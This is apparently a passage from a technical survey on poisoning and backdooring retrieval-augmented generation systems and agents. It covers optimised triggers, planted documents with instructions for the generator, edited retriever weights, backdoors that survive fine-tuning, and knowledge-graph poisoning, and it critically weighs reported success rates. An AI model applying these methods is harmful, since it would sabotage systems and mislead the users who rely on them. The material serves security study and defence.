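Some words cannot serve as triggers. A word works as a trigger only if some vector $v$ scores above the top-k cutoff for questions that contain the word and below the cutoff for questions that do not. If the cutoff were the same for every question, a flat boundary would then separate the two groups of question vectors. A word that barely changes a question's vector leaves the groups mixed together.

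Chaudhari and colleagues ran the retrieval attack on 198 words taken from real search queries. They called a word viable if the attack succeeded more than once, and about half the words met this low threshold. They could partly predict viability by comparing the average vector of 50 questions containing the word with that of 50 questions without it. The further apart the averages were, the more likely the word was to be viable. An attacker can run this check without building a corpus or optimising any text. The main experiments used well-known names, so their success rates don't carry over to a word picked at random.

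The retriever matters as much as the trigger. In the main experiments, which used Contriever, the planted document was not retrieved for between 0 and 10.7 percent of questions. For the triggers Xbox, Netflix and LeBron James, the failure rate was 29 to 62 percent against Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever and 7 to 48 percent against a fine-tuned version of Contriever. Those documents were optimised against the retriever under attack. A document made for the original Contriever reached the top five only 16 percent of the time with the fine-tuned version, and never with Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever. However, a document built with MS-MARCO questions reached the top five every time on a different corpus, Natural Questions. So the attacker needs to know which retriever the system uses but not what else is in the corpus.

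### Steering the generator

Once the document is in the top-k, some generators obey a plain command in it to refuse or to express a hostile opinion. For the others, a second stage of the attack searches for a generator string that makes the reply more likely to begin with words the attacker has chosen. The search requires the generator's weights. It adapts a known method for breaking safety training and changes several tokens at a time to save computation.

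In the hostile-opinion tests, the stage raised the success rate by about 38 percentage points on average for two of the four open models, Vicuna-7B and Gemma-7B. The attack succeeded without it on the other two, Gemma-2B and Llama 3 8B.

Chaudhari and colleagues tested the attack with five goals, three retrievers, seven generators and thirteen triggers. Their main tests used MS-MARCO's corpus of more than eight million passages and gave the generator the top five retrieved passages. They tested each trigger on 25 questions in which the word occurred naturally, and each figure is an average over three runs.

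| Goal | Generator | Success with attack | Same behaviour without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | Four open models | 67–100% | 7–57% |
| Express hostility to the trigger's subject | Four open models | 80–96% | 0% |
| Email the retrieved passages to the attacker | Llama 3 8B | 64% | not reported |
| Insult the user | Vicuna-7B | 52% | not reported |
| Threaten the user | Llama 3 8B | 28% | not reported |

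Insults and threats count as one goal, harmful output. The fifth goal is to make the generator print the retrieved passages. It has no success rate because the researchers instead measured how closely the output resembled those passages. Vicuna models copied the most.

The last column matters for judging the refusal results because these systems often declined to answer before the attack. Gemma-7B already refused 57.3 percent of the questions about Spotify, and the planted document raised this only to 66.7 percent. With Vicuna-7B, the same trigger raised refusals from 16 to 100 percent.

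The hostile-opinion figures have no such baseline problem, but they cover different kinds of output. Some outputs were pure abuse, while Llama 3 8B, which had the highest rate, tended to open with a statement of hatred and then answer the question helpfully. A user would see at once that something was wrong but would still get the information.

The attack succeeded less often against larger commercial models. With a refusal command and no generator string, it succeeded on 51 to 68 percent of questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 11 to 25 percent with GPT-4. The results for these two models don't include a refusal rate without the attack, so the planted document may have caused fewer refusals than the figures suggest. Both models are several generations old as of late 2026.

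### The test on Chat with RTX

The researchers also attacked Nvidia's Chat with RTX (now ChatRTX), which answers questions from files on the user's computer. They knew the generator was a compressed version of Mistral 7B, but not which retriever the product used. They optimised a document against Contriever, left out the generator string, and added one file to the product's default collection of gaming articles. When they asked about Xbox, the planted passage ranked first and the generator opened its answer with a hostile statement.

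Another test used about 50,000 emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, with "credit" as the trigger. When a question contained the word, the generator printed the retrieved emails. A similar question about finance without the word did not retrieve the planted document.

This result is surprising because the documents transferred poorly between retrievers in the laboratory. The planted file had little competition in the small gaming collection, but that can't explain the result with the emails. The product's retriever may resemble Contriever. Chaudhari and colleagues give example conversations but no success rate, so we know that the attack can work on a real product but not how often. They disclosed the attack to Nvidia.

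### BadRAG's topics as triggers

A single-name trigger misses some questions on its subject. Someone interested in the US Republican Party may ask about Donald Trump, red states or abortion without naming the party. *BadRAG* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a group of terms as the trigger. The terms are frequent ones collected from news outlets and Wikipedia entries on a topic, and the attack is designed so that any one of them activates it.

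Their loss compares a triggered question with all the plain questions at once:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{e^{s(q \oplus t,\,p)}}{e^{s(q \oplus t,\,p)} + \sum_i e^{s(q_i,\,p)}}\right]$$

This is the contrastive formula used to train retrievers, without a temperature, and with the triggered question as the positive and the plain questions as the negatives. The attacker uses it to change the passage instead of the retriever's weights, which stay fixed. Phantom's loss weights every plain question equally, but this one puts most weight on the highest-scoring plain questions, which are most likely to retrieve the passage by accident.

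A group of terms is harder to cover than one name, because the terms move a question's vector in different directions. Ten passages optimised directly for the whole group succeeded on only 29.6 percent of triggered questions, and even 200 succeeded on only about 72 percent. Using one passage per term works but requires planting many documents. Xue and colleagues started with one passage per term, grouped those whose vectors were close together, and then optimised a single passage for each group. Ten of these merged passages succeeded on 98.2 percent of triggered questions. They report this as 0.04 percent of the corpus, which is right for their smallest corpora, of about 23,000 passages. Ten passages are about 0.0004 percent of the 2.6 million in Natural Questions.

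The 98.2 percent figure is also for Contriever. Across three datasets, at least one planted passage reached Contriever's top ten for over 99 percent of triggered questions. The range was 30 to 82 percent for ANCE, the retriever of Xiong and colleagues, and 17 to 43 percent for Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever. Without a trigger, the rate stayed below 0.6 percent for all three. In these tests, Xue and colleagues inserted the trigger terms at random places in existing questions, so a question about something else might contain a politician's name, whereas real users who mention a politician mostly want to know about that politician.

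The tests of biased answers were more natural. Xue and colleagues had ChatGPT write 300 open-ended questions on each topic, such as a request to analyse Trump's immigration policy. They planted real news articles that were accurate but one-sided, then had ChatGPT judge the tone of the answers. GPT-4's answers about Trump were negative 0.22 percent of the time with a clean corpus and 72.0 percent with ten planted passages. For TikTok, the share rose from 3.0 to 79.2 percent. The rise was smaller for questions about Chinese people, from zero to 29.7 percent, perhaps because models have had more training on how to discuss race. Passages written to be hostile produced negative answers about Trump only 4.2 percent of the time.

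ChatGPT also scored the quality of GPT-4's answers about Trump, and the score barely changed, from 7.56 to 7.31 out of ten. Readers have much less reason to suspect such an answer than Llama's declarations of hatred, and checking the planted articles for false claims would find none.

BadRAG's other goal was to make models refuse to answer. A planted command to ignore the context produced refusals only 2.4 percent of the time. A planted claim that the context was private raised the refusal rate to 74.6 percent for GPT-4 and 99.5 percent for Claude 3 on Natural Questions. The attack exploits the models' training to protect privacy, which may be why Claude 3, the more cautious model, refused more often.

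### AgentPoison's optimised triggers

Phantom and BadRAG fit a document to a given trigger, whereas *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) optimises the trigger itself. It targets agents, systems in which a language model plans and carries out actions. An agent may keep a memory of past requests and how it handled them. When a new request arrives, the retriever finds the most similar past requests, and the agent uses those records as examples.

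The attacker plants a few records in this memory. Each contains an ordinary request with the trigger added, together with the action that the attacker wants. The search then looks for a trigger that minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L_{\text{uni}} = -\frac{1}{N|Q|}\sum_{n}\sum_{j}\big\lVert E(q_j \oplus t) - c_n\big\rVert, \qquad L_{\text{cpt}} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{j}\big\lVert E(q_j \oplus t) - \bar{E}(t)\big\rVert$$

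$E$ is the encoder, $Q$ is a sample of ordinary requests, and $c_1, \dots, c_N$ are the centres of clusters of ordinary records. The uniqueness loss $L_{\text{uni}}$ falls as triggered requests move away from all these clusters. The compactness loss $L_{\text{cpt}}$ falls as triggered requests gather around their average, $\bar{E}(t)$. Minimising both losses selects a phrase that moves any request into the same nearly empty region, where the planted records also lie because they contain the phrase. The search also requires the trigger to read fairly naturally and to make the agent choose the target action.

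With both losses, a question-answering agent's retriever returned only planted records for 65.5 percent of triggered requests. This fell to 25.5 percent without the uniqueness loss and to 38.6 percent without the compactness loss.

Chen and colleagues attacked three agents:

| Agent | Memory or knowledge base | Planted records | Target action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | about 23,000 past experiences | 20 | Stop suddenly |
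| Question answering | about 10,000 Wikipedia passages | 4 | Give a wrong or useless answer |
| Health records | about 700 past experiences | 2 | Delete a patient's data |

On average, the retriever returned only planted records for 81.2 percent of triggered requests, and the attack had its final effect in 62.6 percent. The average attack success rate above 80 percent in the paper's abstract describes retrieval. Accuracy without the trigger fell by less than one percentage point.

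Even the 62.6 percent probably overstates the effect of the planted records, and the retrieval result is better supported. For the question-answering agent, any wrong or unhelpful final answer counted as a successful attack, and one version of that agent answered only 51 percent of questions correctly before any attack. On that version, a rival method filled the retrieved set with planted records in 1.2 percent of cases and never produced the target action in those cases, yet it still scored 45.1 percent on final effect. AgentPoison scored 72.5 percent there, so its real advantage is much smaller than 72.5 points.

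Optimised triggers transferred fairly well between retrievers, including a closed one from OpenAI, which gives them a practical advantage over Phantom's documents. An attacker can therefore optimise a trigger on a public retriever and use it against a private one. Chen and colleagues suggest that triggers transfer because a region far from ordinary text for one retriever is likely to be far from it for others trained on similar data.

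The planted records can be as truthful as BadRAG's articles. For the driving agent, Chen and colleagues took real experiences in which stopping was the right decision and added the trigger to the request. An auditor would find a sensible action in every record, but the agent could still learn from the retrieved examples to associate the trigger with stopping.

### Who supplies the trigger

In Phantom and BadRAG, ordinary users unknowingly supply the trigger when they ask about a company, person or party the attacker has chosen. The attacker doesn't have to contact the system after planting the document, and anyone who asks is a potential victim. Such natural triggers therefore suit propaganda and attacks on reputations, which aim to reach many people who have no connection with the attacker.

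AgentPoison's trigger is a short phrase that hardly anyone would type by chance. To get it into a request, the attacker must use the agent directly or control some text that becomes part of other people's requests. This limits who can be attacked, but it lets the attacker choose when the attack happens, which may matter more when the goal is to stop a car or delete a record. The planted documents also face little competition, even on a popular subject, because the trigger moves the request to a region of the embedding space with almost no legitimate documents.

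The two designs also differ in how easily an operator would happen to find them. If one question in 1,000 mentions the trigger, a test on 200 randomly chosen questions would miss it with probability $0.999^{200}$, or about 82 percent. A company that checked what the system wrote about the company's own name would find a Phantom document almost at once, but no sample of ordinary requests is likely to contain AgentPoison's phrase.

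## Backdoors in the retrieval model itself

Phantom, BadRAG and AgentPoison do not change the retriever's weights, so they depend on associations that an unaltered retriever already makes. This limits the choice of trigger, and about half the words that Chaudhari and colleagues tried did not work. An attacker who can change the weights can create a backdoored retriever, in which a trigger such as a word, a topic or a single question fetches an unrelated passage.

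Attackers can alter a retriever's weights in three ways. They can add poisoned question–passage pairs to a victim's training data, train the retriever themselves and hand over the finished model, or directly edit a small part of a finished model, which needs far less data. Most of these attacks also plant documents in the corpus so that the altered retriever has something harmful to return, but one from September 2026 works on a corpus that the attacker has not altered.

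### Grammar mistakes in the training pairs

In the attack by Long and colleagues, the trigger is bad grammar. They copied 27 types of mistake from a collection of student essays, such as missing articles and wrong verb forms, and inserted each about as often as the students had made it. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker adds mistakes to 20 percent of the training questions and to the passages that answer them. Each passage still answers its question, so a check of the pairs would find no wrong matches.
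2. The victim trains a retriever on the poisoned and clean pairs together.
3. The attacker plants ungrammatical passages, on any subject, in the corpus.
4. A user makes a mistake in a question, and the retriever ranks the planted passages higher than their content deserves.

A simplified model of the contrastive loss shows why the second step works. Let $c$ be the part of a score that comes from content, and let $b$ be a bonus that the retriever adds when the question and the passage both contain mistakes. For a poisoned question, with the temperature set to one, the loss is

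$$L = -\log \frac{e^{c^+ + b}}{e^{c^+ + b} + \sum_{\text{clean}} e^{c_j} + \sum_{\text{poisoned}} e^{c_j + b}}$$

where the two sums run over the clean and the poisoned negatives. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^b$ gives

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{c^+}}{e^{c^+} + e^{-b}\sum_{\text{clean}} e^{c_j} + \sum_{\text{poisoned}} e^{c_j}}$$

A larger bonus therefore shrinks only the terms for clean negatives. Suppose the right passage has a content score of 2 and there is just one negative:

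| The negative | Its content score | Loss with no bonus | Loss with a bonus of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and clean | −3 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Hard and clean | 2 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Hard and poisoned | 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Grammar adds almost nothing when the negative is easy, because content already separates it from the right passage. A hard negative matches the question about as well as the right passage does, so grammar becomes the quickest way to tell them apart. If the negative also contains grammatical mistakes, scoring passages higher for mistakes doesn't help.

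The victim's choice of negatives therefore matters a lot. Hard negatives found with BM25 are nearly all clean. Negatives reused from the training batch include other poisoned passages, about 25 of the 127 when a fifth of the data is poisoned. Each of these trains the retriever not to match an ungrammatical question with an unrelated ungrammatical passage, which is the match the attacker wants. Long and colleagues tested this explanation on WebQuestions, a question-answering dataset, by removing the poisoned passages from the batch negatives. The table gives the share of questions for which a planted passage reached the top five.

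| Negatives for each question | Questions with mistakes | Questions without mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 127 from the batch | 3.45% | 0.10% |
| 63 from the batch, 64 hard | 10.33% | 0.25% |
| The same, with poisoned passages removed from the batch negatives | 50.10% | 7.19% |
| 128 hard | 59.94% | 14.47% |

The jump from 10 to 50 percent is good evidence for the explanation. But an operator would notice the attack if the retriever were trained only on hard negatives. The last column shows that such a retriever returned a planted passage for one in seven questions that contained no mistakes, probably because it had hardly ever seen an ungrammatical passage as a wrong answer to a grammatical question.

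The main experiment used 127 batch negatives and 128 hard negatives, and searched the same 21 million Wikipedia passages as Karpukhin and colleagues. Long and colleagues added mistakes to 10,000 randomly chosen passages and treated these as the attacker's. Across five question sets, at least one of these passages ranked in the top five for 9 to 52 percent of questions with mistakes and at most 1.5 percent of questions without. For the top 50, the range for questions with mistakes was 31 to 74 percent. Accuracy on clean questions stayed within about one percentage point of a normally trained retriever's.

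The main comparison does not test a normally trained retriever on the ungrammatical questions, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the poisoned training. The planted passages were also unrelated to the questions. A generator that receives a stray advertisement among five passages is unlikely to repeat it unless the text also contains instructions for the generator.

### Fine-tuning that ties a topic to one document

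Clop and Teglia (2024), in *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation*, planted a document that contains instructions. Their attacker gives the victim a corpus with this one malicious document and a dataset for fine-tuning the retriever. Most pairs in the dataset are legitimate, but some match questions about a chosen topic with the malicious document. Fine-tuning changes only the question encoder, so the document vectors stay fixed while the vectors for questions on the topic move towards the malicious document's vector.

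Clop and Teglia tested the backdoor on two topics. The planted document for Alzheimer's disease contained an instruction for the generator to add a link, and the one for nutrition contained an instruction to advertise a food delivery service. For comparison, they also planted passages that ChatGPT wrote on each topic and used a retriever without the backdoor. The table gives the share of questions on each topic for which a planted document ranked first.

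| Topic | Corpus | Planting alone | Backdoored retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 3,633 medical documents | 63% | 100% |
| Alzheimer's disease | Over 5 million Wikipedia passages | 17% | 99% |
| Nutrition | 3,633 medical documents | 14% | 97% |
| Nutrition | Over 5 million Wikipedia passages | 6% | 98% |

The backdoor helps most with nutrition, a broad subject with no single keyword that a planted text could match. Ranking the planted text first also helps at the generation stage, because the tested models followed a planted instruction most often when it appeared near the top of the retrieved documents. In the complete system, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B followed the instruction for 91 to 100 percent of questions, compared with 17 to 92 percent for Vicuna 7B.

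A victim who measured retrieval quality on ordinary questions would see about the same improvement from poisoned fine-tuning as from honest fine-tuning. On the medical documents, the top result was relevant for 48 percent of these questions before fine-tuning, 52 percent after honest fine-tuning, and 51 or 52 percent after poisoned fine-tuning. Clop and Teglia acknowledge that the attacker's difficulty is getting the victim to fine-tune on the attacker's data in the first place.

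### Several triggers in one retriever

*TrojanRAG* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) removed that step. The attacker trains the retriever and publishes it with a poisoned knowledge base, and the victim only has to download them. The attacker also installs several backdoors at once. Some triggers are meaningless letter pairs that the attacker types, while others are ordinary openings such as "can you tell me", which users type without knowing that they are triggers. In the question-answering tests, the false answer depended on the question word, so triggered "who" questions led to "Jordan" and triggered "where" questions led to "China".

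A language model wrote five passages supporting the false answer to each poisoned question. For Natural Questions, this produced 6,000 passages for 1,200 questions, in a knowledge base of about 5.2 million. Contrastive training then used those passages as positives for the triggered questions and randomly chosen passages as negatives. To strengthen the match, the language model also reduced each false answer to a short subject-relation-object statement, which served as an extra positive. In plots of the vectors, each trigger's questions form a cluster separate from clean questions and from those with other triggers. This separation is why several backdoors can share one retriever without interfering with each other.

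Cheng and colleagues measured the exact-match rate, the share of responses that contain the attacker's answer. On Natural Questions with Vicuna as the generator, this rate rose from 5 percent to 90 percent with the letter pairs and to 89 percent with the ordinary openings. For questions without a trigger, the share of responses containing the correct answer went from 42 percent to 39 percent with the letter-pair backdoor and to 44 percent with the ordinary-opening backdoor.

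However, the 5 percent comes from a system with an unmodified retriever and no planted passages, so the rise combines the effect of the backdoor with that of 6,000 tailored texts. *PoisonedRAG* showed how much such texts can do by themselves. Clop and Teglia's comparison is better evidence of what altering the retriever adds. The exact-match rate before the attack also varied a lot between generators. With ChatGLM, it was already 57 percent and rose to 83.5 percent.

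### Editing the weights for chosen questions

Fine-tuning on thousands of pairs is more than an attacker needs to target one question. In *DisarmRAG*, published at the computer security conference CCS, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) edited the retriever instead. They had found that generators often reject false passages when the system prompt tells them to check what they read, so their attack plants false passages like *PoisonedRAG*'s along with an instruction not to question the retrieved text. An unmodified retriever would not return this instruction, because it has nothing in common with the user's question. Adding enough matching words to get it retrieved makes the text look like gibberish.

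The edit has to bring the question and the instruction together without disturbing anything else. Dai and colleagues first trained a small neural network, the editor, on 100 examples. The attacker then computes the gradient that would bring the question and the instruction closer, and the editor turns it into two narrow matrices, $U$ and $V$. Their product is the change to one of the retriever's weight matrices:

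$$W' = W + UV^{\top}$$

Both $U$ and $V$ have only $r$ columns, far fewer than $W$ has rows or columns, so this is a low-rank change, with rank $r$. If $W$ were 768 by 768, it would have 589,824 entries, but a change of rank 4 could be specified with 2 × 768 × 4 = 6,144 numbers. For an input $x$, the layer's output changes by $U(V^{\top}x)$, which is close to zero unless $x$ has a sizeable component along one of the columns of $V$. The layer's output therefore stays almost the same for most texts.

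The editor's training objective has two parts. A contrastive loss pulls the target question and the planted instruction together, with a similar question and a similar but harmless instruction as the negatives. A second term penalises any movement of the target question $q$ or the similar question $n$:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \big(1 - E_q^{\text{old}} \cdot E_q^{\text{new}}\big) + \big(1 - E_n^{\text{old}} \cdot E_n^{\text{new}}\big)$$

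The instruction's vector moves the most, since the questions' vectors have to stay where they are. This helps the attacker because moving a question's vector would change which legitimate passages the question retrieves, while no user is searching for the instruction.

Training the editor for one question took under six minutes, and each edit took about 2.5 seconds. In tests on two versions of Contriever, the instruction reached the top five results for 96 to 100 percent of target questions. GPT-4o mini, with a cautious system prompt, gave the attacker's answer to 94 percent of the Natural Questions targets, compared with 48 percent under the white-box version of *PoisonedRAG*. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 did so for 95 percent.

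Dai and colleagues checked for side effects on BEIR, a standard collection of retrieval benchmarks. When they edited Contriever for one target question, nearly all of its scores on the three main datasets fell by less than one percentage point, and the largest fall was 1.1 points. The 94 percent success rate also comes from this setting, in which they edited the retriever separately for each question. When one edit had to cover 25 questions, some scores fell by as much as 5 points, and the success rate on Natural Questions was 78 percent. A single-question edit had larger side effects on GTE, another public retriever, lowering its scores by 2.3 to 3.5 points.

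CAREAttack, presented by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems*, covers 100 questions in one edit. It calculates the weight change $\Delta W$ with a formula instead of training an editor. For each target question $i$, the method records the input $k_i$ to a layer and computes the desired change $r_i$ in the layer's output. Ridge regression then finds a small $\Delta W$ for which $\Delta W k_i \approx r_i$ across the questions. Questions with similar inputs may need opposite changes, so the method puts them in separate groups and removes the parts of the groups' updates that conflict. A short round of training then repairs the results for other questions. In Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a public retriever, the edit changed 1.58 percent of the weights.

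Liu and colleagues planted five false passages per question. On Natural Questions, editing the retriever raised the average number of these passages in the top five from 2.65 to 4.93. *PoisonedRAG* averaged 4.57 on the same dataset without changing the retriever, so the gain over well-made planted text is small. The main advantage of the edit is that the passages no longer need to start with a copy of the question, which a filter might spot. An attacker could even use passages already in the corpus.

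### A tampered retriever over an untouched corpus

*Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) describes an attack based entirely on that last possibility. The attacker supplies a retriever, and the victim uses it to index a collection that the attacker cannot edit, such as official manuals or published scientific papers, so every document the system retrieves is genuine.

The victim in their study is an agent that searches repeatedly. A language model reads the question, writes a search query, reads the results, and then decides whether to answer or search again. Bad results can therefore spoil the next query and the decision to stop, as well as the answer. The attack is also harder, because the agent's queries change from round to round and the attacker controls none of them. However, each search combines the agent's new query with the user's original question, which helps the attacker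 because a trigger in the question is present every time. An agent that sent only its own queries might drop the trigger after the first step.

The agent was based on Qwen2.5-7B, searched Wikipedia, and read three passages per round. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two retrievers, E5 and Contriever, in three ways, each for a different attack.

The first attack withholds evidence. During training, the positive for each triggered search was one of the passages that the original retriever had ranked lowest, so the backdoored retriever learned to return irrelevant text. In most tests the researchers added the trigger to existing questions, using "author", "how" or a pair of hash signs. They scored answers with F1, which measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the results for "author":

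| Dataset and retriever | Original retriever | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, E5 | 55.5 | 54.0 | 25.6 |
| HotpotQA, Contriever | 51.0 | 51.1 | 26.6 |
| TriviaQA, E5 | 72.2 | 72.4 | 46.7 |
| TriviaQA, Contriever | 70.3 | 70.0 | 46.8 |

A stray word in a question might also confuse a retriever without a backdoor, and the table doesn't report that case. A second test rules this out as the main cause by giving the original and backdoored retrievers the same 90 questions, all of which already contained "author". With E5 on HotpotQA, F1 was 56.4 for the original retriever and 21.7 for the backdoored one. The test also shows that ordinary users can trigger the backdoor by accident.

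The second attack makes the retriever keep returning one existing document to the agent. Xu and colleagues chose the Wikipedia article on Pavia Cathedral and used it as the positive example for every triggered search. Across both retrievers and both datasets, the article appeared in every search round for at least 99.8 percent of triggered questions and ranked first in more than 99.7 percent of rounds. Without the trigger, it appeared for fewer than 3 percent of questions.

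F1 fell by 22 to 30 points in this attack, although the article took only one of the three slots. The question's vector probably moved close to other irrelevant articles as well as the cathedral article, and those filled the remaining slots. A real attacker would choose a more useful document, perhaps a flawed study or a one-sided news report. The experiment is strong evidence that the attacker can control what the agent reads, but it did not test whether the agent would adopt a document's claims.

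The third attack wastes the victim's time and money. Xu and colleagues used records of earlier searches to train a separate model to predict whether the agent would stop after reading a given passage. They then trained the retriever to answer triggered searches with passages that tend to keep the agent searching. At the strongest setting, searches took 78 percent more rounds on HotpotQA and 88 percent more on TriviaQA. The agent processed 81 to 87 percent more text and took 80 to 126 percent longer to answer, and its F1 fell by 24 to 29 points. In the cathedral tests, the agent averaged about two rounds or fewer without the trigger, so the increase probably amounts to one or two extra searches per question. One user would barely notice this, but an operator who pays for every token might if the trigger were a common word.

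### Whether further training removes the backdoor

Many operators fine-tune a downloaded retriever on their own data, but this may not remove a backdoor. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored E5 model with the "author" trigger on 27,500 clean training pairs, for between 5 and 30 epochs, or passes through the data. They also tried setting the smallest 30 percent of the weights to zero before fine-tuning. Neither method removed the backdoor. The best version of each scored 25.5 on triggered HotpotQA questions, compared with 25.6 for the untreated model. Clean training pairs probably contain the trigger too rarely to teach the retriever a different response.

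A third method adds a second backdoor and then trains it away, in the hope of removing the original too. In one version, the second backdoor worked on all 512 training pairs that the researchers checked after adding it and on none after they trained it away, but the original backdoor remained.

An attacker can also run a brief version of the same procedure to make a backdoored retriever harder for standard detectors to recognise, while the attack keeps working.

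Liu and colleagues also report that 82 to 94 percent of CAREAttack's gain survived fine-tuning on clean data. This test was easy on the attacker because the fine-tuning adjusted only the attention layers and never retrained the weights the attack had edited, which were in a different kind of layer.

### Who would install a tampered retriever

The attacks ask very different things of a victim:

| Attack | What the victim takes from the attacker | What the attacker also plants |
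|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | Training data | Ungrammatical passages, 10,000 in the main test |
| Clop and Teglia | Fine-tuning data and a corpus | One document, supplied with the corpus |
| Cheng and colleagues | A retriever and a knowledge base | Five passages per poisoned question |
| Dai and colleagues | A retriever | One instruction and several false passages per question |
| Liu and colleagues | A retriever | Five passages per question in the tests, but possibly none |
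| Xu and colleagues | A retriever | Nothing |

Dai and colleagues make the fullest argument that victims would install such a model. They looked at Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model. Text encoders, the type used as retrievers, account for over 45 percent of the site's downloads. One popular retriever, BGE-M3, has at least 355 fine-tuned variants and 67 compressed ones, and a Korean variant has more than 85,000 downloads. A developer who needs a retriever for Korean or for Spanish law, or one small enough for a laptop, may have little choice but to trust a stranger's version. The site's safer file format keeps malicious code out of a download, but it cannot reveal tampering with the weights. Developers also tend to choose retrievers by their benchmark scores, which these attacks barely change.

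These figures show that attackers have an opportunity, but they don't document an actual attack. A downloaded model is not necessarily deployed, and an attacker still has to persuade people to choose the tampered variant over the original developer's release. Users can easily verify an exact copy of an official model by comparing checksums, because any change to the weights changes the file's checksum. This check doesn't work for a fine-tuned variant, because its weights are supposed to differ from the original's.

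Someone who publishes a retriever also doesn't know who will install it. *DisarmRAG*'s edit works only if the new owner's users ask the chosen question and the attacker can also get text into that owner's corpus. Dai and colleagues suggest that an attacker could keep uploading new versions with new targets, but each victim would have to install the update. The attacks in *Backdoor in the Loop* are easier to spread this way because a common word can be the trigger on any system and a Wikipedia article is likely to be in many collections. Public downloads therefore seem better suited to broad sabotage than to giving one company's customers a particular false answer.

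An insider, such as the retriever's operator, has none of these difficulties. Liu and colleagues give the example of an online shop that edits its own retriever to favour certain products.

A backdoored retriever also takes more work to remove than a planted document, which the operator can delete. Different retrievers generally map the same passage to different vectors, so an operator who replaces the retriever usually has to re-encode the whole corpus.

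## Poisoning the knowledge graphs used for retrieval

The attacks described so far target systems that search a collection of separate passages. Other systems search a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are entities, such as people, places and products, and whose links are the relations between them. Two entities and the relation that links them form a triple, such as (Paris, capital of, France). Graph-based RAG uses these connected facts to answer questions, which helps when no single passage contains the whole answer.

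An attacker can poison the source text before a language model turns it into a graph, or write false triples directly into the graph. To poison the text, the attacker only needs to add or edit a document that the system will index. Writing triples requires permission to edit the graph, which users of public graphs such as Wikidata have but users of a company's private graph normally would not.

### From documents to a graph

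Microsoft's GraphRAG, the best-known system of this kind, builds its graph in four steps:

1. Software cuts the documents into chunks.
2. A language model reads each chunk and lists its entities and relations, with a short description of each.
3. Software merges the lists, so that mentions of the same entity become one node.
4. A clustering algorithm groups closely linked entities into communities, and a language model summarises each community.

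GraphRAG uses local search for questions about specific entities. It finds the entities whose descriptions are most similar to the question, then gives the generator those entities, their relations, the matching community summaries and some source text. It uses global search, which relies on the community summaries, for questions about the whole corpus. LightRAG, a lighter alternative, combines a graph with ordinary passage search.

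### One false relation, several wrong answers

Suppose a graph about ferries records that the *Ardent* has a Type K engine. It also lists the fuel, service port and maker of the Type K and of another engine, the Type M. An attacker adds one false relation, that the *Ardent* has a Type M engine. The last column shows the answers if the generator uses the false relation.

| Question | True path | Answer after the attack |
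|---|---|---|
| What fuel does the *Ardent* burn? | *Ardent* → Type K → diesel | Methanol |
| Where do mechanics service its engine? | *Ardent* → Type K → Port Hale | Norvik |
| Who makes its engine? | *Ardent* → Type K → Brandt | Olsen |
| Who owns the *Ardent*? | *Ardent* → Hale Ferries | Hale Ferries (unchanged) |

Everything the graph states about the Type M is true, so a single false link was enough to change three answers. The attack in *PoisonedRAG* would need separate planted texts for each question.

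### Why simple planted passages lose force

A text in the style of *PoisonedRAG* might state that the *Ardent* burns petrol. Ordinary RAG would pass that sentence to the generator unchanged, but in graph-based RAG a language model must first extract the claim, and it may leave it out. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also observed in *GraphRAG under Fire* that when a chunk contains both true and false claims, the model tends to write the accurate description.

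A false relation in the graph must still rank high enough to be retrieved. GraphRAG ranks relations between two selected entities first, then favours entities with many links. In the ferry example, the Type K has four links, while petrol would have one because no other relation in the graph includes it.

Liang and colleagues tested black-box *PoisonedRAG* on four sets of about 300 questions that each required combining several facts. Its success rate was 11 to 31 percentage points lower on GraphRAG than on ordinary RAG. *KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger average drop on three datasets, one of which Liang and colleagues also used. On those three, *PoisonedRAG*'s success rate averaged 79.8 percent on ordinary RAG, 40.1 percent on GraphRAG's local search and 10.7 percent on its global search. Global search ranks whole communities, and a few planted sentences have little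 effect on the summary of a large community.

### GragPoison's shared relations

GragPoison, the attack in *GraphRAG under Fire*, exploits shared links like those in the ferry example. The attacker must know the target questions and can add text to the corpus, but cannot see the corpus, the graph or the models.

The attack first asks a language model to break each question into steps and guess which relations it depends on. If $X$ is the set of target questions and $R_x$ the relations that question $x$ needs, the attacker wants the smallest set $R$ that includes at least one relation from every question:

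$$\min_R |R| \quad \text{such that} \quad R \cap R_x \neq \emptyset \ \text{ for every } x \in X$$

A greedy search finds an approximate solution by repeatedly choosing the relation that covers the most remaining questions. In the ferry example, "*Ardent* has engine" covers three.

For each chosen relation, the attacker plants text that asserts a false relation that competes with it and explains why the two conflict. For example, the text might say that the *Ardent*'s Type K engine was replaced in a recent refit. The attacker then plants more text linking the false entity to five supporting entities, and those entities to the original subject. This gives the false entity more connections and places it in a community with other entities that retrieval is likely to select for the question, so both its relations and its community summary rank higher.

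GPT-4o wrote the planted texts in these tests, and GPT-4o-mini ran GraphRAG:

| Questions | PoisonedRAG on ordinary RAG | PoisonedRAG on GraphRAG | GragPoison on GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MuSiQue) | 88.4% | 57.6% | 89.2% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 76.1% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 75.8% |
| Cyber-security | 97.4% | 68.4% | 96.4% |

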